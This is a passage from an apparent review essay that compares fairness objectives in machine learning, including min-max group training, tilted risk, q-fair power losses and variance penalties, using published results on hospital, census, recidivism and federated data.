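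Small samples are less likely to explain the results of *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The study used records of 212,140 patients from Stanford's hospitals, along with two smaller intensive care databases, to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions. It grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, and compared average-loss training on everyone with separate models, balanced sampling, tuning for the worst group and five versions of min-max training.

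With few exceptions, no method beat ordinary training on all the data for any group, including the worst. One exception was balanced sampling, which made the predicted probabilities of death more accurate for Black patients, reducing their calibration error from 0.0065 to 0.0030. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that the alternatives based on average loss usually did better than min-max training. Their comparison may be slightly unfair to min-max training, because they kept the network settings that had worked best for average-loss training. They also warn that large data sets and flexible models may hide benefits that would appear with smaller data sets and models.

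Min-max training across age groups made predictions of death in hospital worse, with a higher loss and a lower AUC, particularly for younger patients. Differences in how hard the groups' outcomes are to predict probably explain part of this. In the Stanford data, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 89 died in hospital, compared with 0.7% of those under 30. A model that simply predicted each group's death rate for every patient in it would have a cross-entropy of 0.171 for the older group and 0.041 for the younger. Min-max training on raw loss therefore concentrates on older patients even if the model already performs well for them.

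One version of the training subtracted this baseline from each group's loss, which gives a rough form of regret. It did the least harm, but the version that set the weights by AUC did the most, so unequal death rates can't be the whole explanation. Different groups also look worst off when measured by AUC. Under ordinary training, the youngest and oldest patients both had an AUC of 0.73, the lowest of any age group. For the youngest, the 95% interval ran from 0.64 to 0.80. Only about 170 of them died, and about a quarter of those deaths were in the test data. With so few deaths, it is hard to identify the worst group, let alone confirm that a method has helped it.

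Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data on the groups that a model serves badly, or recording features that make their outcomes easier to predict.

### A recent test on the Adult data

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Adult census data, as Mohri and colleagues had. Konti, Shen and colleagues propose their own method and include ordinary min-max training as a baseline, so they had no incentive to make min-max training look good. Their six groups combine race (white, Black or other) with the income label. They trained small neural networks on data with equal numbers of people at every level of education and tested them on data with the original mix of education levels. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the best group's accuracy calculated by adding the range to the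 worst group's accuracy.

| Training | Worst group | Best group | Range | Mean of the six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 8.2% | 99.7% | 91.5 | 54.7% |
| Min-max | 56.1% | 81.8% | 25.7 | 69.5% |
| Konti and colleagues' method | 61.3% | 80.6% | 19.3 | 71.5% |

Here, min-max training raised the worst group's accuracy by 47.9 points, lowered the best group's by 17.9, and cut the range by 65.8. Just over a quarter of the reduction in the range came from the best group getting worse. That is still a much better trade-off than in the running example, where nearly three quarters of the reduction came from the best group's loss.

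The result has less to do with race than the grouping suggests. A model that predicted a low income for everybody would get three groups entirely right and three entirely wrong, for a mean group accuracy of 50%. The average-loss model's mean was 54.7%, so it had learned little more than that most people in the data earn less than $50,000. Most of the gap is probably between high and low earners, whatever their race. Giving the two labels equal weight might have closed much of it, but Konti and colleagues did not test that.

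The improvement also depended on who was in the test data. When Konti and colleagues varied the share of highly educated people from 10% to 90%, min-max training's worst-group accuracy was only about 40% to 45%. Min-max training covers every mixture of the six groups, but this does not protect a model when the people within a group change. Konti and colleagues' own method also accounts for shifts within each group, and its worst-group accuracy stayed between 60% and 63%.

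## Objectives that penalise the spread directly or stop short of the maximum

Min-max training narrows the spread of losses across groups only as a side effect, and with three or more groups it can widen the spread. A developer who wants similar losses can add a penalty on the spread to the objective, or choose an objective between the average and the maximum loss. Comparing such objectives with min-max training also tests the claim that min-max training reduces variance, because an explicit penalty should add little if min-max training already does this well.

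Objectives that penalise the spread directly or stop short of the maximum cannot, by definition, achieve a lower training loss for the worst-off group than an exact min-max solution. If one of them seems to help that group more, the reason must be imperfect optimisation, evaluation on new data or the use of a measure other than the loss.

### Tilted risk

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed an objective with a single setting t, the tilt. For k groups of equal size it is

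(1/t) × ln of the mean of exp(tL₁), …, exp(tLₖ).

For small t, this objective is approximately the mean loss plus (t/2) × the variance, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss. The Kullback–Leibler penalty on the group weights, with strength λ, gives the same objective with t = 1/λ.

The paper illustrates the tilt with three losses that depend on one number θ: (θ + 0.2)², (θ − 0.2)² + 0.1 and (θ − 1.2)². Average-loss training gives θ = 0.4, where the losses are 0.36, 0.14 and 0.64, with a mean of 0.38 and a variance of 0.042. At t = 2, the exponentials of t times each loss are 2.05, 1.32 and 3.60. The logarithm of their mean is 0.844, and dividing by t gives a tilted risk of 0.422, which matches the approximation. At t = 10, the tilted risk is 0.537, while the approximation gives 0.589.

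During training, each loss is weighted in proportion to its exponential. At θ = 0.4 and t = 2 the weights are 0.29, 0.19 and 0.52, so training moves θ towards 1.2, the value that minimises the third loss. No weight reaches zero, so a tilted objective never leaves one group worse off without benefiting another. Min-max training can do so when several models have the same maximum loss.

### Raising each loss to a power

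The same four researchers had already proposed q-fair federated learning in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019). They adapted a rule for sharing capacity among the users of a wireless network. Their objective raises each client's loss to the power q + 1 and adds up the results, weighted by each client's share of the data. Setting q = 0 gives average-loss training, and a large enough q gives min-max training.

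At q = 1 the objective penalises the variance exactly, because the mean of the squared losses equals the squared mean plus the variance. For the three losses at θ = 0.4, that is 0.186 = 0.144 + 0.042. The model with the lowest mean squared loss can't have a lower mean loss than the average-loss model, so its variance can't be higher. Min-max training lacks this guarantee. The argument holds for any number of groups and any set of models, as long as the losses are non-negative and both models are exact minimisers with the same group weights. Raising any group's loss also raises the objective, so levelling down never improves it.

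Multiplying every loss by ten doesn't change which model a given q selects, but t must be ten times smaller to have the same effect. Adding a constant to every loss weakens the effect of q but doesn't change which model a given t selects.

| Objective | θ | The three losses | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.400 | 0.360, 0.140, 0.640 | 0.380 | 0.205 |
| Tilted, t = 2 | 0.475 | 0.456, 0.176, 0.525 | 0.386 | 0.151 |
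| Power, q = 1 | 0.483 | 0.466, 0.180, 0.515 | 0.387 | 0.148 |
| Min-max | 0.500 | 0.490, 0.190, 0.490 | 0.390 | 0.141 |
| Variance alone | 0.529 | 0.531, 0.208, 0.450 | 0.397 | 0.137 |

Here a pure variance objective lowers the standard deviation by only 0.004 more than min-max training does, and it raises the largest loss from 0.490 to 0.531. The tilt of 2 achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in the largest loss, with a little over half of the increase in the mean.

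Raising t does not always keep reducing the spread. Suppose a model must make a single guess for four groups whose true values are 0, 0, 0.8 and 1, with squared error as the loss. Average-loss training guesses 0.45, and the standard deviation of the group losses is 0.064. Raising t to about 5 moves the guess to roughly 0.466 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.062. Raising t further increases the spread, and at the min-max guess of 0.5 the standard deviation is 0.069, higher than under average-loss training, although the largest loss has fallen from 0.303 to 0.250. The losses are convex and the model can guess any number, so the failure doesn't depend on having only a few unusual models to choose from.

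The 2020 paper says without qualification that the variance of the loss decreases as t increases. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) proves the full theorem, which is narrower and applies to generalised linear models. It guarantees that the ordinary variance falls when t rises slightly above zero. At larger t, it guarantees a fall only in a weighted variance that gives more weight to examples with high losses, and in the four-group example the ordinary variance rises.

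### Tests on federated clients

Li and colleagues tested the power objective on four data sets with many clients. The table shows accuracy on new data, in per cent, for average-loss training and for the power objective with the chosen q.

| Data | q | Average | Worst 10% of clients | Best 10% | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0 → 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 | 724 → 472 |
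| Vehicle sensors | 0 → 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 | 291 → 48 |
| Tweets | 0 → 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 | 697 → 509 |
| Shakespeare | 0 → 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 82 → 54 |

The variance fell by 45% on average, but much of that came from the vehicle data, and the other three reductions average about a third. Most of the narrowing came from gains among the worst clients, which were far larger than the losses among the best, and the average across clients barely changed.

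Rebalancing might explain some of this. Li and colleagues also tried weighting all clients equally, which tended to give more uniform accuracies on the training data but less uniform ones on new data. They suggest that fixed equal weights make the model overfit to clients with very few examples, while the power objective reduces a client's weight once its loss is small.

They then compared the objective with min-max training on the Adult and Fashion-MNIST data that Mohri and colleagues had used. The standard deviations for Fashion-MNIST are calculated from the three class accuracies.

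| Training | Adult: doctorate | Adult: others | Shirt | Pullover | T-shirt | Clothing: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 69.9% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 9.1 |
| Min-max | 73.0% | 82.6% | 71.4% | 81.0% | 82.1% | 4.8 |
| Power, smaller q | 74.1% | 82.7% | 74.2% | 78.9% | 80.4% | 2.6 |
| Power, larger q | 74.4% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 77.9% | 78.7% | 1.7 |

The power objective beat min-max training on the spread and on the worst group. The worst-group result can't come from the objective itself, which only approximates the maximum. The min-max runs were erratic, with an uncertainty of 4.2 points on shirts against 0.3 for the smaller q, and the min-max objective is harder to optimise because its slope jumps when the worst group changes. Mohri and colleagues had reached 74.5% on shirts with min-max training, about the same as the power objective here. I read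 the result as a case for smoother training. Moving from the smaller to the larger q makes the groups slightly more equal, but shirts gain only 0.5 points while pullovers lose 1.0 and T-shirts 1.7.

In meta-learning, where Collins and colleagues made the variance claim, the evidence is thin. On Omniglot, q = 0.1 lowered the variance of accuracy from 93 to 86, but each figure has an uncertainty of more than 20.

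### Modest settings in later work

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept an adjustable setting between the average and the maximum. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that worst-group performance generally improves as its robustness setting rises, but the gains level off at modest values of the setting, while overall error stays fairly stable. Its main experiments use a setting of 0.05, which leaves most of the weight on average accuracy.

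*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) sets the robustness parameter η during training instead of leaving the choice to the developer. Neither extreme is safe under the paper's bound on worst-group loss, because the bound includes a bias of η/2, which grows with η, while a smaller η makes the trained model more sensitive to individual training examples, especially if the smallest group is small.

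*Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) adapts the tilt to data that arrive one example at a time. With a single example, the logarithm in ordinary tilted risk cancels the exponential, so the tilt has no effect on the loss. The online objective restores the effect, but the tests cover robust regression and detecting a rare class, not gaps between groups of people.

Two newer papers report results for plain min-max training. In *FAST-CAD* (2025), a method for diagnosing strokes, the gap between groups fell from 12.8% to 2.3% over 500 passes through the data. That compares the start of training with the end, so it doesn't show how far average-loss training would have narrowed the same gap. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a less favourable result on one artificial data set, where min-max training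 raised minority accuracy from almost zero to about 50% but made the model less confident and less accurate on the majority groups.

### Adding the variance to the loss

The most direct way to penalise the spread is to add a multiple of the variance to the mean loss. Khani and colleagues did this for logistic regression on four data sets, once with the variance across individuals and once with the coarse variance between groups. They measured both variances separately for each true label, because refusing a loan to a reliable borrower and granting one to a defaulter have different consequences. Halving the individual variance raised the average loss by 2–3%, and halving the coarse variance raised it by 1–2%.

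On COMPAS, average-loss training left Black and white defendants' false positive rates 18 percentage points apart and their false negative rates 30 points apart. A strong coarse penalty reduced both gaps to 4 points and lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 65.6%. The false-positive gap also reversed direction. Khani and colleagues did not compare these penalties with min-max training.

Penalising individuals can work better than penalising the groups directly. On the German credit data, with only 1,000 records, the individual penalty substantially reduced the coarse variance on new data, but the coarse penalty did not. Group averages are harder to estimate from few records, so the coarse penalty may have been fitting noise.

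A penalty on individual losses has a different weakness, which is its sensitivity to mislabelled data. The longer version of *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) returns to the HIV data, with the rare class cut to about a twentieth the size of the common one. Duchi and Namkoong's robust objective raised accuracy on the rare class from 50.3% to 62.2%. With 30% of the labels shuffled, the same objective lowered it from 24.0% to 5.1%, presumably because wrong labels produce the highest losses and so receive the most weight.

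The paper's remedy uses a positive tilt between classes and a negative tilt within each class, so that training gives more weight to the class the model does worse on but ignores that class's most extreme examples. This reached 83.6% with clean labels and 77.8% with shuffled ones. However, a small subgroup the model serves badly can look exactly like a set of wrong labels, and a negative tilt would then ignore the people most in need of help.

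Jung and colleagues penalise the spread between groups within each class. For example, people over 40 in one ethnic group are compared only with people over 40 in other ethnic groups. Their method, FairDRO, calculates the group weights from classification errors over the whole training set but trains the model on cross-entropy. On income, recidivism, face and comment data, it gave the best or nearly the best trade-off between accuracy and the gap between groups when compared with nine other methods. Ordinary min-max training was not one of the nine.

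They also tried adding the corresponding variance of cross-entropy losses directly to the objective. That did worse on every data set and failed to converge on the online comments, so including the spread in the objective does not guarantee that training will reduce it. The theory links the two approaches closely, so much of the difference probably comes from the choice of loss and from noisy variance estimates in small batches.

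### When everyone does equally badly

A variance penalty used on its own fails even if it is optimised perfectly. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and the loss is squared error. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 for every person, so the variance of its loss is zero. Minimising variance alone would select this model over an accurate one that makes occasional mistakes.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, therefore minimise the spread of individual losses only among models whose mean loss is no higher than a set limit. They call the result harmless when the limit is the lowest achievable mean loss. In the two-group running example, only the average-loss model, q = 3/4, meets that limit, so the gap remains 0.549. Raising the limit to 0.612 would allow q = 0.6. Harmless fairness can help only if several models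 have about the same average loss, which is more plausible for a large network.

The VFair algorithm doesn't need the developer to know the limit in advance. At each step, it gives every example a weight equal to a constant plus the number of standard deviations by which its loss exceeds the mean. The constant must be large enough that the step still lowers the mean loss, and at least the mean loss divided by the standard deviation, so that no weight is negative. When the second condition determines the constant, the weights are proportional to the losses, as in the power objective with q = 1.

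The table gives squared errors on new data, multiplied by 100. The worst-case method works without group labels and protects any large enough set of people with high losses.

| Data | Training | Overall error | Worst group | Gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | Average loss | 12.88 | 19.75 | 7.33 | 4.89 |
| Law school | Worst case | 24.85 | 24.98 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Law school | VFair | 12.95 | 19.08 | 6.63 | 3.66 |
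| COMPAS | Average loss | 23.08 | 24.49 | 2.50 | 3.23 |
| COMPAS | Worst case | 24.97 | 25.05 | 0.12 | 0 |
| COMPAS | VFair | 23.15 | 23.83 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The worst-case method produced the useless model that predicts about 0.5 for everybody. This nearly eliminated the gap, but on the law school data it made the worst-off group's error a quarter higher than under average-loss training. VFair reduced that group's error slightly without significantly changing overall error, but it closed only a tenth of the gap. On crime data with 16 groups, VFair cut the variance by 23% but the gap by only 2%, as one would expect if most of the variance lies within groups.

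Wang and colleagues found little improvement in classification accuracy, because a loss can change a lot without moving a prediction across the decision threshold. They found more room for improvement on CelebA when they used the F1-score, which combines precision and recall. VFair raised the worst group's score from 70.2 to 75.7 and narrowed the gap from 19.4 to 14.4. The worst-case method narrowed the gap to 3.9, but its overall score fell from 91.4 to 77.5.

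### Penalising the gap or the largest loss

*Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison of these objectives. It adjusts the weights of the training examples to improve one of three objectives on a small balanced validation set: the equal-weight average of the group losses, the largest loss minus the smallest, or the largest loss. Only the objective differs. The table gives the AUC gap between groups and the AUC of the worst group for six of the paper's tests.

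| Data | Gap: average | Gap: gap penalty | Gap: largest loss | Worst: average | Worst: gap penalty | Worst: largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.052 | 0.805 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| Adult, race | 0.090 | 0.290 | 0.163 | 0.755 | 0.540 | 0.694 |
| Bank marketing | 0.099 | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.675 | 0.686 | 0.649 |
| Credit default | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.612 | 0.545 | 0.674 |
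| Crime | 0.071 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.643 | 0.500 | 0.629 |
| Titanic | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.944 |

The gap penalty produced a smaller gap than the largest-loss objective in only two of the six tests, and it did worse for the worst-off group in five. The plain average had the smallest gap in three tests, which also suggests that balancing alone can do a lot.

Zeng and colleagues blame conflicts between the groups' gradients. The gap penalty subtracts the best-off group's loss, so it pushes the model to do worse on that group. To address this, they start training with a bargaining phase, which lasts for 15 of the 50 passes through the data, and then switch to the chosen objective. In the bargaining phase, the algorithm looks for the step that maximises the product of the groups' improvements. If two groups' gradients are at right angles and one is twice as large as the other,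 the larger one gets half the weight, so neither dominates. If no step improves every group, the algorithm uses the chosen objective instead.

After bargaining, the gap penalty produced a smaller gap than the largest-loss objective in four of the six tests. On the bank data, its gap fell to 0.029 and its worst-group AUC rose to 0.764, compared with 0.079 and 0.683 for the largest-loss objective, also after bargaining. But the largest-loss objective did better for the worst-off group in four tests. Bargaining also made some results worse, particularly on the credit and crime data. Most of the test sets contain only 3% of the records, so the smaller differences may well be noise.

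The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) also finds mixed results in the wider literature, where better worst-case performance sometimes brings parity between groups and sometimes doesn't. A direct penalty has the clearest advantage when several groups have different losses below the maximum, because min-max training is unaffected by those differences. With two equally weighted groups, a direct penalty closes the gap further than min-max training only when it is strong enough to reward harm to the better-off group. It usually serves the worst-off group better than average-loss training does, but never better than min-max training if both objectives are fully optimised. A moderate tilt or q = 1 seems the more sensible first choice for a developer who cares about both the worst-off group and the gaps between groups, since neither rewards making anyone worse off.
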